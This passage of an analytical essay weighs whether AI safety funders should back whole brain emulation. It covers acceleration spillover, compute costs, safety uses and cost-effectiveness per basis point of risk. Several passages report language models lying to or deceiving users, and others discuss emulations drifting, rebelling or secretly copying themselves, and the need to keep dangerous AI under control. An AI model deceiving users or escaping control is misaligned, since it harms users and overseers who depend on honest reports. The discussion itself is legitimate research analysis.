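### Whether grantmakers could tell the difference

A funder who accepts Byrnes's distinction still has to apply it to real proposals, and the essay argues that funders probably can't. It says that many AI safety researchers have promised a lot of alignment progress in return for a little acceleration, with bad results, and that grantmakers failed to foresee this and funded some of the most harmful work. It compares grantmakers to a buyer at a used car lot who should shop elsewhere because, although the lot probably has a good deal, the buyer can't identify it.

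Byrnes called this an overreaction. He compared it to ignoring every warning of catastrophe because earlier prophecies failed, and said a funder has to examine the particular argument. He would accept some acceleration, but only in return for a large benefit. He noted that the author had co-written a well-known paper on logical induction, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty, and that a rule against even the slightest acceleration would exclude that paper. The author agreed, and said that the paper probably should not have been published.

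Byrnes's own experience partly supports the author's view. He described a researcher who moved from academic work on new AI methods to an AI safety training programme, and then to a nominally safety-focused nonprofit, while continuing what Byrnes considers some of the worst capabilities research. Byrnes believed the man was sincere, and expected such people to convince their friends, colleagues and government regulators, just as they had convinced themselves. A grantmaker with no background in neuroscience would be at least as easy to convince.

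Open Philanthropy relied on two scientific advisers in 2016, which shows how much a funder may have to trust a few people's judgement. A funder could make this judgement easier by choosing projects whose subject limits the harm they could do, such as a map of the hypothalamus, which contains some of the neuron groups that interest Byrnes. A proposal to work out how neurons in the cortex change as they learn would be much harder to judge, however good the applicants' intentions.

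### The one-day estimate

An appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, written mostly by Claude, puts a number on the spillover. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day. The calculation goes as follows, where T is the number of years until AGI:

1. Neuroscience speeds up AI progress by about 3%. Over T years, that brings AGI forward by 0.03 × T years.
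2. The world spends $1 billion to $2 billion a year on neuroscience relevant to how brains compute. At $1.4 billion a year, $100 million is 7% of one year's spending, or 0.07 ÷ T of the spending over the whole period.
3. The grant's share of the effect is 0.03 × T × 0.07 ÷ T = 0.0021 years, or about 0.8 days.

The time until AGI, T, cancels out of the calculation because a longer wait gives neuroscience more time to contribute but makes the grant a smaller share of total spending. The appendix labels the result an acceleration "per year of AI timeline", which would mean about eight days if AGI were ten years away. But its calculation gives 0.8 days in total, with low and high estimates of 0.2 and 4 days.

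The 3% comes mainly from a list of 20 major innovations in deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's AI. The appendix rates how much each one owed to neuroscience:

| Period | Strong influence | Weak influence | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–1997 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2011–2022 | 0 | 2 | 11 |

The two advances that neuroscience strongly influenced are the idea of a neural network and the convolutional network, a design for processing images. The 13 it did not influence include backpropagation, the standard method for training networks, and the transformer, the design behind large language models. From this record, the memo puts neuroscience's contribution to AI progress at a generous 20% over the field's whole history, about 5% over the past 15 years and almost nothing over the past five. Many smaller improvements, such as better training recipes and cleaner data, also had no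 connection with neuroscience.

Even some of the ideas that AI appears to have taken from neuroscience were developed in AI first. In temporal-difference learning, a program improves its predictions by comparing each one with the next. Richard Sutton developed the method in 1988 from psychology and mathematics, and neuroscientists found a similar signal in the brain's dopamine system nearly a decade later. The memo also cites Gershman, who argues that ideas have mostly moved from AI to neuroscience.

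The spending figures are weaker evidence. The memo compares $100 billion to $200 billion a year for AI research with $2 billion to $4 billion for relevant neuroscience. It argues that if neuroscience contributed much more than its roughly 2% share of the spending, AI companies would be making a huge mistake by not funding more of it. But companies can read published neuroscience for free. They might leave the funding to governments even if the research were very useful to them, because any company that paid for it would also be helping its competitors.

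The list of innovations is also limited as evidence about emulation. The essay's author accepts that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI, but attributes this to how little neuroscientists have worked out about the brain so far, and the essay is about a project that gets much further. The author expects ordinary neuroscience to produce little that is dangerous any time soon, and thinks an emulation project is worse because it has to find whatever makes the brain intelligent. The one-day estimate assumes that a dollar spent on emulation is no more useful to AI developers than an average dollar of relevant neuroscience. If it were ten times as useful, the central estimate would rise to about eight days, and if it were a hundred times as useful, to about eleven weeks.

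### How a rare breakthrough changes the estimate

The memo also considers a case in which neuroscience contributes nothing for years and then supplies one crucial idea. Machine learning might stall because it lacks something fundamental that the brain has, and neuroscientists might be the first to find it. In the appendix, the author assumes a 20% chance of this in each decade and a gain of five years if it happens. The expected gain is then one year per decade, or 10%, which is also the high estimate for neuroscience's contribution. The author calls these assumptions generous.

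If the figure is 10% rather than 3%, a $100 million grant would bring AGI forward by about 2.6 days on average. Relevant neuroscience would cost about $14 billion over the decade, so the grant would be about 0.7% of the total. Its share of the 20% chance of bringing AGI forward by five years would be about 0.14%, or roughly 1 in 700. Otherwise, the grant would have no effect.

A funder might reasonably care more about that chance than about the average, because losing five years of safety research could be disastrous if researchers were still far from solving alignment, while losing a day is trivial. The chance also depends on what the money pays for. If a programme on the learning rules of the cortex were ten times as likely as average neuroscience to find the missing idea, its chance would be about 1 in 70.

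A breakthrough from brain research would speed up AI most if machine learning stalled, so recent progress in AI has made one less likely to matter. Emulation will probably take too long to help before AGI, which also limits the harm it could do. Some harm is still possible, because partial results would come earlier than a whole emulation.

A funder also has to assume the same odds of success when estimating the benefits and the harms. If emulation research will probably achieve little before AGI, both its benefit and its spillover into AI development are small. If a funder expects a grant to produce a working model of how neurons learn, it should also expect AI developers to study that model.

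## What a finished emulation could do for AI safety

Advocates have proposed three uses for a human emulation. Emulating trusted safety researchers could let them work faster or in many copies. Engineers could enhance an emulation step by step into a superintelligence that began as a human. Scientists could also study an emulation as a working example of human values while they design ordinary AI.

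*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of what neuroscience could contribute, describes a workshop whose participants rated emulation as potentially the most valuable neuroscience approach to AI safety and also the least feasible. The 2026 memo's author questions the value too, arguing that even an emulation that arrived in time would be expensive to run and hard to trust. Large safety funders haven't published a view on either point. The philosopher Bradford Saad once thought emulations might help with alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals people intend, but he has become pessimistic, partly because he expects emulations to arrive too late.

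### Running trusted researchers faster

This use is the main attraction of davidad's plan. People who fear that AI is advancing faster than safety research usually want to slow AI down or make safety researchers more productive. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* presents uploading as a third option, running the same researchers faster. It compares this with OpenAI's proposal to build an automated alignment scientist, but suggests that a copy of a human might come with a better guarantee of good motives than a language model.

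An emulated researcher would have to be able to learn, and davidad's uploads probably couldn't. They could answer questions about what they already knew, but alignment research takes months, and they would need notes to remember what they had tried the day before.

### What an emulation would cost to run

The memo prices an emulation in H100s, data-centre chips that each hold 80 gigabytes in fast memory and rent for about $2 an hour. The calculation goes as follows:

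1. A human brain has 170 trillion synapses. The computer needs about 32 bytes for each one, to store where it connects, its strength, its recent activity and the variables that let it learn. That comes to more than five petabytes, or five million gigabytes.
2. Storing some of these numbers less precisely reduces the total to about 3.5 petabytes. Deleting the weakest synapses might reduce it to two.
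3. The chips have to hold all of this while the emulation runs. Two petabytes would fill 25,000 H100s, which the memo rounds down to 20,000. Its full range is 10,000 to 40,000, depending mainly on how many synapses the emulation can do without.
4. At $2 per chip, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. The range is $20,000 to $80,000.

Nobody has checked whether a detailed brain model still works after losing its weakest synapses. If those synapses have to stay, the price is at the top of the range.

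The estimate also assumes efficient software. A simple program would update every synapse 10,000 times per second of brain time and need 400,000 to a million chips, mainly because it would have to move so much data in and out of memory. But neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so more than 99.9% of those updates would change nothing. A program that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives could avoid most of this work. By the memo's estimate, it would run 10 to 50 times faster overall, although nobody has published a test of the method on close to 20,000 chips.

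The number of chips also limits how fast the emulation can run. The program advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and every chip has to finish one step before any can start the next. With 20,000 chips, each would handle about 4.3 million neurons and need about 11 microseconds per step. At ten times human speed, a step could last only 10 microseconds, so the chips would fall behind even if they could exchange signals instantly. The memo puts the maximum at about five times human speed, which allows 20 microseconds per step. More chips would allow higher speeds but cost more.

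Even five times human speed looks optimistic by the memo's own figures. The chips would have to move at least 10 petabytes of synapse data a second to run at human speed, and at least 50 to run at five times that. Twenty thousand H100s can move 60 petabytes a second at best, but by the memo's estimate they would achieve only 10–30% of this because the data is scattered across memory. That is enough to run at close to human speed. The largest simulation so far, which ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips in 2024, was about 120 times slower than a real brain.

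### Comparison with experts and AI systems

A senior expert costs about $200 an hour. An hour of the same person's work from an emulation would cost $40,000 at human speed, or $8,000 at five times human speed, which is 40 to 200 times as much. Running one emulation all year would cost about $350 million.

Chips are also scarce. The memo uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. One percent of them could run 20 emulations, which at five times human speed would do the work of about a hundred people. A funder could hire a hundred people for far less, unless there were too few suitable people or the work had to finish within months.

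AI systems are cheaper still. In the memo's example, an AI model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulation would take several hours and cost about a million times as much. This exaggerates the difference, because an AI system doing serious research produces far more text than appears in the final document. But even if it produced a thousand times as much text, the AI system would still be about a thousand times cheaper. The chips for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, or about 200 if future models need 100 chips each.

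An emulation is therefore worth its price only for work that requires a particular human. More hours of skilled thought alone would not justify the expense.

### How the price could fall

A simpler model of the neuron would save little memory, because synapses take up nearly all of it. Chips with more memory would help directly. The largest saving might come from distillation, in which engineers train a small artificial network to reproduce what a larger system does.

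The memo cites an estimate by Carlsmith that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough for the brain's cognitive work, several hundred times fewer than the emulation needs. About 15 H100s could do that much arithmetic for $30 an hour, less than the human expert costs. But those chips have only 1.2 terabytes of memory, so the two petabytes of synapse data would have to shrink more than a thousandfold. Carlsmith's estimate is also for matching what brains do in general, and a faithful copy of one person might need more.

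The cost of distillation would depend on the training data. The small network might learn quickly if engineers could train it on the activity of each brain region, but they would get far less information per hour from the emulation's outward behaviour alone. The memo's author guesses that engineers could affordably compress a person's next few seconds of behaviour, but doubts that they could capture how someone's beliefs and memories change over years. The full emulation would have to live through a year to provide one example of a year's development, which would take about ten weeks and $70 million at five times human speed. Putting a person through this to produce training data may also be wrong.

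Compression could also remove the reason for wanting an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* points out that a language model trained on someone's diary will probably invent an answer about a childhood event the diary never mentions, whereas an emulation would recall the event or admit that it could not. A distilled network would be trained on much better data than a diary, but it might still go wrong in situations its training did not cover. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Lisa Thiergart raised a similar worry that a network trained to predict brain activity might learn to match a person's responses by a method other than the brain's and then behave unpredictably in new situations.

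In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth proposes skipping the scan and training a network from scratch to predict what one person does next. At first, the network would receive up-to-date recordings from the person's brain, which would make prediction easy. The recordings would then become more and more outdated, so the network would have to learn how the person thinks. The environment would need careful design so that the network wouldn't also have to predict the outside world. Wyeth has not tested the idea and expects the result to use computing power much less efficiently than ordinary AI.

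According to the memo, even a compressed emulation would probably perform worse than AI built for the job. Evolution was limited to slow chemical signals, and much of the brain does things that are irrelevant to abstract thought. A faithful copy would have the same inefficiencies.

### Enhancing an emulation

A more ambitious plan is to make the emulation itself superintelligent. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* summarises three reasons Bostrom gave for thinking emulation might be a safer route to AGI. People have long experience of understanding minds like their own. Emulations should inherit human motives. Emulation also requires so much scanning equipment that the world should be able to see it coming.

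The survey also finds a weakness in each. People may not be able to follow a mind that runs much faster than theirs. Human motives include aggression and a desire for power. Early, crude emulations might speed up work on later ones, so progress could still be sudden. But an emulation only has to be safer than the alternatives, and a superintelligence that kept even some of its original concern for people might be far better than one that never had any.

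The hard part is making someone much more intelligent without changing what they care about. Wyeth thinks an emulation could safely write its own software tools, as long as it understood why they worked. He doubts that tools would be enough to keep up with AI, so the emulation would also have to become a better reasoner, which he considers an open research problem. A cruder method is to make many copies, alter each one slightly and keep the most capable. This would select for intelligence without protecting anyone's values, and most of the altered copies would probably be damaged.

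According to the memo, a synthetic AI may be a better starting point. Developers choose its architecture, so they may find the effects of a change easier to interpret than in a copied brain. Small chemical changes already alter people's personalities, and a large increase in intelligence would be a much bigger intervention. Engineers could enhance one volunteer a little at a time while unmodified colleagues watched for problems. But the plan needs a moratorium, because AI developers would have to stop and wait, even though AI would by then be more capable and easier to improve.

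### Studying an emulation's values

Scientists who only wanted to study human values could manage with a few slow emulations. Wyeth gives one reason they might need emulations. He suspects it is very difficult to build an AI that is smarter than a person and shares that person's goals unless the AI contains an emulation of that person. He argues that an AI learning a person's goals by watching what they do would need a more detailed model of them as it faced more varied decisions, until the model amounted to an emulation. A scan would then be a more direct way to get one.

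Wyeth has no proof of this, and he discusses some apparent counterexamples. Parents care about their children without being copies of them, and some altruists seem to share the goals of many other people. He answers that parents shape their children's values as well as serving them, and that altruists who agree on today's priorities might still want different worlds in the end. He accepts, though, that altruists may be a real exception.

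An emulation would also allow new experiments. Scientists could return it to exactly the same mental state a thousand times and ask the same moral question with one word changed. A thousand one-hour interviews would cost $40 million at $40,000 an hour.

According to the memo, cheaper methods would probably provide most of what AI developers need. Language models have already learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and psychologists can interview and test living people. Research on the brain's reward circuits could also produce useful results long before anyone finished an emulation. An emulation would also represent only one person. Wyeth accepts this because he doesn't believe in shared "human values" and wants each AI to serve a single individual. A fair sample of humanity would require scanning many people, and current scanning methods would kill them.

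Some advocates hope that emulations could spend a very long time working out what humanity should want. The memo describes this as the hardest case to emulate, speed up and check. An error in the learning rules might not affect an afternoon's interview but could change the conclusions an emulation reaches after a thousand years of thought.

### Whether the copy would keep its original's judgement

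All three uses depend on an accurate emulation. Patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, which suggests that the brain's moment-to-moment processing tolerates damage fairly well. Mood, learning and personality are more sensitive to chemistry, so an inaccurate emulation might speak fluently and remember its past but have worse judgement than the original person. The memo raises the concern that uploading could produce someone who is "effectively drunk or insane".

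A participant in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* was more optimistic, because people roughly understand how human minds work and can usually recognise when something is seriously wrong with one. The participant worried about a "humanish" system, which would seem human but work differently inside. Researchers could check for this by comparing the causes of the emulation's responses with the causes of responses in a living brain.

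This would be a good test of quick reactions, but it would be harder to use on changes that take months, because scanning destroys the original brain and leaves nothing to compare the emulation with. Friends and colleagues could say whether the emulation still seemed like the person they knew, but not whether a new opinion came from an error or an ordinary change of mind.

### Whether a perfect copy would be trustworthy

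Wyeth is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, and thinks that for some people the two could have almost identical goals. He considers this proof that a more capable mind can be aligned with a less capable one. But he expects the copy to drift unless it keeps studying the original, and thinks it might rebel if the original forced it to work without reward. Destructive scanning would leave no original to study or serve. Everyone else would have to decide whether they trusted the volunteer, and people willing to die for an experimental procedure may be unusually tolerant of risk.

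A perfect copy of a person could still have dangerous motives. In *A world of competing human emulations*, a commenter on Wyeth's essay argued that large differences in power have led to abuse throughout history and that uploading could create larger differences than ever before. Another pointed out that some people's values are badly at odds with everyone else's. Someone replied that people would put an enormous amount of work into planning for these risks if uploading began to look practical.

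An emulation would also face conditions no person has experienced. It could wake up to find several copies of itself, or edit its own brain. In *How much would it cost and how useful would an upload be?*, one user wrote that an emulation that behaves like a human is aligned by definition. Another replied that errors, enhancements and thousands or even millions of years of experience could turn it into something quite different.

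The hardware makes some of these dangers less likely. An emulation running at five times human speed would need 200 years to gain 1,000 years of experience, and one that needs 20,000 advanced chips would struggle to copy itself in secret. Distillation would weaken both limits by producing a smaller, faster network, which would be cheaper to use but also easier to steal or duplicate.

### How trustworthy AI looks in 2026

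According to the memo, it isn't obvious that an emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI system. Developers can see much more of what happens inside language models than inside human brains, and by the time emulations exist, they will have spent far more effort designing and testing AI. The difference in visibility may be smaller than it sounds, because an emulation is also software and researchers could record every neuron in it, though they would still have to learn what the recordings meant.

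Davidad has become much more optimistic about AI since proposing his plan. In *Dialogue*, a 2026 debate with Gabriel Alfour, he said that at some point between GPT-4 (2023) and Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025), language models had come to understand what it means to be good. He told Vals, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, that AI development would probably lead to systems that could end the period of acute danger in a broadly acceptable way. He put the remaining risk at 5–8%, which he still considered unacceptable. He also no longer wants recognisably human systems to keep control of the long-term future, which removes one reason for wanting emulations.

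Davidad's evidence is mostly his own conversations with the models. He said that existing benchmarks do not measure this understanding well, and that question-and-answer tests do not capture it at all. Alfour disagreed, saying that the models regularly lied to him or tried to deceive him, and that they gave contradictory moral answers depending on how the question was phrased. Davidad accepted that language models still often try to deceive their users, but he compared them to a calculus student who understands the subject and still makes mistakes in an exam.

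A faithful copy of a careful, honest person would probably be more reliable than a system that often tries to deceive its users. But emulations will probably arrive after AGI, so they would have to compete with later AI systems. If those systems are trustworthy, emulations will add little. If they are not, a trusted emulation could be very valuable, but people would have to keep dangerous AI under control long enough to build and test one.

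## A worked estimate of what a grant would buy

The 2026 memo ends by estimating how much a grant for emulation would reduce existential risk. Its author, writing in a personal capacity, concludes that spending $100 million before AGI arrives would lower the risk by about 0.03 basis points, or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. He describes the calculation as deliberately very stylised. No large safety funder has published a similar estimate for emulation.

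### Why only worlds with a moratorium count

The memo gives emulation no value unless governments enforce a moratorium. Without one, emulations would probably arrive too late and cost too much to compete with AI systems that developers had kept improving. A moratorium would give researchers time to finish an emulation and use it.

The calculation applies only to a moratorium that begins after AGI exists, because the memo's timetable of about a year depends on AGI doing most of the research. The moratorium must also let AGI continue that research while preventing anyone from building a more capable system.

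### The calculation

For a grant of $100 million, the steps are as follows:

1. The grant brings the first human emulation 0.3 months nearer, or about nine days.
2. There is a 0.3% chance that those nine days decide whether the emulation arrives before the moratorium collapses.
3. There is a 10% chance that emulations are useful for safety at all, and a 10% chance of a moratorium if they are. The chance of both is 1%.
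4. If both are true, having emulations before the moratorium collapses lowers existential risk by 1,000 basis points, or 10 percentage points.
5. The expected benefit is 0.003 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points. The grant costs 0.1 billion dollars, and 0.03 ÷ 0.1 = 0.3 bp/bn.

At that rate, a funder would pay about $3.3 billion per basis point. The memo also gives results for a smaller and a larger grant:

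| Grant | Months nearer | Risk removed (basis points) | bp/bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.15 | 0.015 | 1.5 |
| $100 million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| $1 billion | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The author thinks the $10 million grant could be above the funding bar and the $1 billion grant is considerably below it. The case for going beyond $10 million is weaker than the table suggests, because raising the grant to $100 million would take another $90 million and remove only another 0.015 basis points, or 0.17 basis points per billion dollars.

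### How much time the money would save

The author expects AGI to redo or overtake most of the work that people do on emulation beforehand. He therefore assumes that everything the field achieves before AGI would shorten the later work by three months at most. The grant gets credit for its share of the field's spending:

| Years until AGI | Field's spending before AGI | Share from a $100 million grant | Months saved by the whole field | Months credited to the grant |
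|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | $250 million | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | $600 million | 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 | $3 billion | 3% | 3 | 0.1 |

The shares match if the grant is added to the spending in the second column. The answer stays close to 0.3 months for most dates because the field can achieve more over a longer wait, but the grant is then a smaller share of total spending.

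A grant saves no time if a government would have paid for the work anyway, but it could save more than its share of the credit suggests if the work is neglected. The memo mostly rules out this larger saving by assuming that functionalization, the slowest step after AGI, needs near-AGI capabilities and can't meaningfully be done in advance. But at the memo's prices, $100 million would pay for about a million measurements of how neurons change. If those measurements let researchers skip even one later batch of lab-grown neurons, they would save the one to three months that the neurons take to mature, and the result would be 1 to 3 bp/bn.

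The memo estimates that a $10 million grant would save 0.15 months, without explaining why. The method in the table gives only 0.01 to 0.05 months, depending on when AGI arrives. Diminishing returns could justify a higher figure, since a funder would presumably pay for the best projects first. Without that adjustment, the $10 million grant scores between 0.1 and 0.45 bp/bn, about the same as the $100 million one, and the suggestion that a small grant might clear the bar loses most of its support.

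### Why nine days would rarely matter

The grant matters only if the moratorium collapses during the nine days between when emulations would arrive with the grant and when they would arrive without it. Nine days make no difference if the moratorium is certain to last, because emulations will arrive eventually, or if it is certain to collapse within weeks, because they will be too late either way.

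To estimate the chance of that, the memo assumes that the moratorium has the same chance, h, of collapsing each month. T is the number of months it takes to build an emulation, and Δ is the number of months the grant saves.

1. The chance that the moratorium survives for T months is e<sup>−hT</sup>, where e is about 2.718.
2. If it survives that long, the chance that it collapses in the next Δ months is about hΔ, as long as Δ is short.
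3. The chance of both is V = hΔe<sup>−hT</sup>.
4. V is small if h is very low, because the moratorium hardly ever collapses, and small if h is very high, because it hardly ever lasts T months. To find the peak, set the derivative with respect to h, which is Δe<sup>−hT</sup>(1 − hT), to zero. This gives h = 1/T, so the grant matters most when the average moratorium lasts exactly as long as it takes to build an emulation.
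5. Putting h = 1/T back into the formula gives a maximum of V = Δ/(eT). With Δ = 0.3 and T = 12, that is 0.3 ÷ 32.6, or about 0.9%.

The author lowers this to 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be so convenient. The formula gives these values for other moratoriums:

| Average length of the moratorium | Chance that the nine days matter |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 0.7% |
| 1 year | 0.9% |
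| 2 years | 0.8% |
| 5 years | 0.4% |
| 10 years | 0.2% |

The chance is 0.3% if the average length is about three and a half months or about seven years. Any average length in between gives a higher chance, so the author's reduction is somewhat too large, but correcting it could at most triple the result.

If an emulation took two years to build after AGI, the maximum would fall to about 0.5%. The emulation would also need time to do something useful before the moratorium collapsed, which has the same effect as a longer T.

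### Usefulness and stakes

The 10% chance that emulations are useful is the author's judgement. He counts them as useful only if copies of particular trusted people would provide a safety benefit that nobody could get more cheaply. He doubts this because emulations would be expensive to run, the copies might be inaccurate, and ordinary AI is progressing. Someone who expects AI systems to remain deceptive could reasonably choose a much higher number.

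He calls the figure of 1,000 basis points "very underconstrained" and considers it generous. It applies only to worlds where emulations turn out to be very valuable, so it should be much higher than an average over all worlds.

The stakes also depend on how large the other existential risks are. A commenter on Linch's *.01% Fund* (2022), a proposal for a new existential risk fund, illustrated this with a project that removes an independent 1% risk. The project lowers total risk by 100 basis points if there are no other risks, but by only one basis point if other risks have a 99% chance of destroying humanity anyway. Similarly, a trusted emulation would be worth less if some other catastrophe were likely to follow soon afterwards.

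### Whether a moratorium is likely

Political support for slowing AI grew in the second half of 2026, but most of it is for measures much weaker than a moratorium.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools might make a moratorium easier to enforce, but the letter does not ask governments to impose one.

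Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed letting the government block risky training and having companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. A 90-day wait would also be too short to produce an emulation, which would take six months on the memo's most optimistic timetable.

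The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to a moratorium. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September, and it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, *Reason* magazine reported in November. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. An American law would not stop developers in China, so it would also need an international agreement.

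The act would also start its pause earlier than the memo's calculation assumes. If governments stopped AI development before AGI, researchers would have to build emulations without AGI's help, which would take decades. The formula still applies, but it depends on the ratio of Δ to T, so if an emulation took 20 years, a grant would have to speed it up by six months to have the same 0.9% maximum. A broad pause might delay emulation if it also stopped work on the AI tools that biologists use.

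These events make a moratorium easier to imagine, but no major government has committed to one. The memo's 10% therefore looks defensible, while 30% would be optimistic, particularly for a moratorium that begins just after AGI and lasts about a year.

### Changing the inputs

Because the calculation multiplies its inputs, doubling any one of them doubles the result. For the $100 million grant:

| Change | bp/bn |
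|---|---|
| None | 0.3 |
| Emulation comes 0.1 months nearer | 0.1 |
| Emulation comes 1 month nearer | 1 |
| The moratorium has the ideal average length | 0.9 |
| 1% chance that emulations are useful | 0.03 |
| 50% chance that emulations are useful | 1.5 |
| 2% chance of a moratorium | 0.06 |
| 30% chance of a moratorium | 0.9 |
| Stakes of 100 basis points | 0.03 |
| Stakes of 3,000 basis points | 0.9 |
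| 50% chance of usefulness and 30% chance of a moratorium | 4.5 |

The last row multiplies the memo's result by 15. The same two changes would raise the $10 million grant from 1.5 to 22.5 bp/bn.

The 12-month timetable is the best-supported input, because biologists know how long neurons take to mature and how long tissue takes to prepare. The spending figures are projections from what the field receives now. The other inputs are guesses: how much time early work would save, how useful emulations would be, how likely and how stable a moratorium is, and how much is at stake. Reasonable people could disagree about several of these by a factor of five or more, so the result could easily be ten times too high or too low.

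The estimate also depends on the assumption that emulation is worthless without a moratorium. By the memo's figures, a world with useful emulations and no moratorium is nine times as likely as a world with both. If bringing emulation nearer were worth a ninth as much without a moratorium as with one, the estimated total would double.

Commenters on the memo have added little about the numbers. One called emulation a bad investment of time or money, a stronger verdict than the author's.

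### Whether the grant would clear a funder's bar

No large safety funder appears to have published a current bar in bp/bn. The closest figure is Ajeya Cotra's $20 billion per basis point, or 0.05 bp/bn, from Open Philanthropy's earlier work. Even the memo's $1 billion grant would just reach that. But Cotra's figure was a conservative estimate for research on faster responses to new pathogens, and she said work on AI risk was more cost-effective at the time. The bar for an AI safety grant should therefore be higher.

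Linch, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, proposed a bar of 1 to 10 bp/bn in *.01% Fund*. The memo's $100 million grant falls below this range, and its $10 million grant falls just inside it. Linch later called the figures off-the-cuff, thought the true price was more likely higher than lower, and worried that others would rely on them too heavily. Six months after proposing the fund, Linch had not launched it and had no real plans to do so.

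Linch's test is also easier to pass than it looks, because it scores a project on what it would achieve if everything went well. If emulations were certain to be useful and a moratorium were certain to happen, the memo's $100 million grant would score 30 bp/bn. Linch knew such estimates could be badly inflated, and joked that the fund might back projects that together saved ten Earths. He also planned to concentrate on areas where the strategy was clearer than in AI safety, which would probably have excluded emulation.

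NunoSempere offers a stricter comparison. His threshold for rejecting a project outright is about $3 billion per basis point, which is almost exactly what the memo's $100 million grant would cost per basis point. He treats a project that costs more than this as either grossly inefficient or a bet on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. His median estimate for technical AI safety research is about $27 million per basis point, or 37 bp/bn. That is more than 100 times the memo's result for the $100 million grant, and well above the 22.5 bp/bn that the $10 million grant reaches with the more favourable probabilities. But this estimate is very uncertain, and it describes the field's average record, while a funder needs to know what the next grant would achieve.

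A funder's bar can also fall as its budget grows. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its commitments to AI safety grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. A $10 million grant would be about 1% of the 2026 total. Coefficient Giving also says it puts impact ahead of the amount it gives away, so a larger budget does not oblige it to fund weaker projects.

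Staff time may be scarcer than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a forum post recruiting for Coefficient Giving, says the organisation closed a call for proposals so that its staff could work on gaps that had attracted no good applications. Planning that work and finding people to do it take far more staff time per dollar than reviewing applications. This counts against a $10 million emulation grant, the size that scores best in the memo. Evaluating a grant in an unfamiliar area of neuroscience could take a grantmaker as long as evaluating a much larger one in a familiar field, and a calculation in bp/bn leaves out that time.

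### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation counts only the benefit of finishing a human emulation sooner and leaves out anything researchers learn about alignment along the way. A project on the brain's reward circuits, for example, could be a good grant even if nobody ever emulated a person.

The estimate also omits medical benefits, but these would hardly affect existential risk, so a safety funder could reasonably ignore them or look for a medical donor to share the cost. The long-term future is left out as well, and someone who cares mainly about that would need a different calculation.

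The most important omission may be harm from spillover. The memo separately estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI about 0.8 days nearer, and dismisses this as negligible, but the grant's benefit is also tiny. If an extra year to prepare for AGI would lower existential risk by one percentage point (100 basis points), losing 0.8 days would add about 0.2 basis points of risk, roughly seven times the 0.03 that the grant removes. The harm and the benefit would be equal only if the extra year lowered risk by about 14 basis points. For a $10 million grant, again assuming 100 basis points per year, the harm would be about 0.02 basis points and the benefit 0.015.

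The spillover estimate is as uncertain as the rest, and the author thinks neuroscience most likely has no effect on AI progress. If the chance of usefulness were 50% and the chance of a moratorium were 30%, the benefit of the $100 million grant would rise to 0.45 basis points and exceed the harm. But on the memo's central figures, a funder who values extra time before AGI should expect the grant to increase existential risk slightly.

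## The case that brain mapping is a neglected bet

Some critics want safety funders to pay for brain maps even if nobody ever finishes an emulation. They think a map of the circuits behind mammals' innate drives could help engineers give AI systems good motives. Most objections to emulation don't apply to mapping these circuits, because it needs no moratorium, no human volunteer and far less than tens of billions of dollars. The 2026 memo's estimate doesn't cover this kind of mapping.

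### What Byrnes would map first

Steven Byrnes's 2023 case for connectomics depends on the order of discoveries. If researchers understand the cortex before the innate drives in what he calls the Steering Subsystem, he expects AI developers to end up with algorithms powerful enough for AGI and no idea how to make them compassionate. He wants researchers to understand the drives first, ideally long before they understand the cortex.

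He would therefore map the hypothalamus and brainstem, and he cares most about the circuits behind human social instincts. He says almost all the best neuroscientists with a talent for AI study the learning areas instead. They look at the Steering Subsystem only where it sends reward signals to those areas, and rarely ask how the brain calculates the signals.

Biologists who study the hypothalamus tend to concentrate on circuits linked to disease, such as those for hunger. When researchers in Britain and Germany catalogued more than 450 cell types in the human hypothalamus, two of them called the result a milestone in understanding energy balance and obesity, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Cell atlas of the human hypothalamus published*.

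Cell counts give Byrnes's theory some support. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) points out that deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neuron types, although the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons. The preprint's explanation is that learning areas grow by repeating the same module, while steering areas grow by adding specialised cells. But the deep regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which might need many specialised cells whether or not Byrnes is right about rewards.

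Byrnes doesn't assume that anyone could run the map as a working brain, and he explains his doubts in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. He supports Eon Systems' plans to scan brains but doubts its plans to simulate them. He also thinks an emulation with the wrong drives might be as clever as the original person but lack the motives that made that person safe. Work on the drives would therefore help an emulation project too.

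### How innate drives could inform AI training

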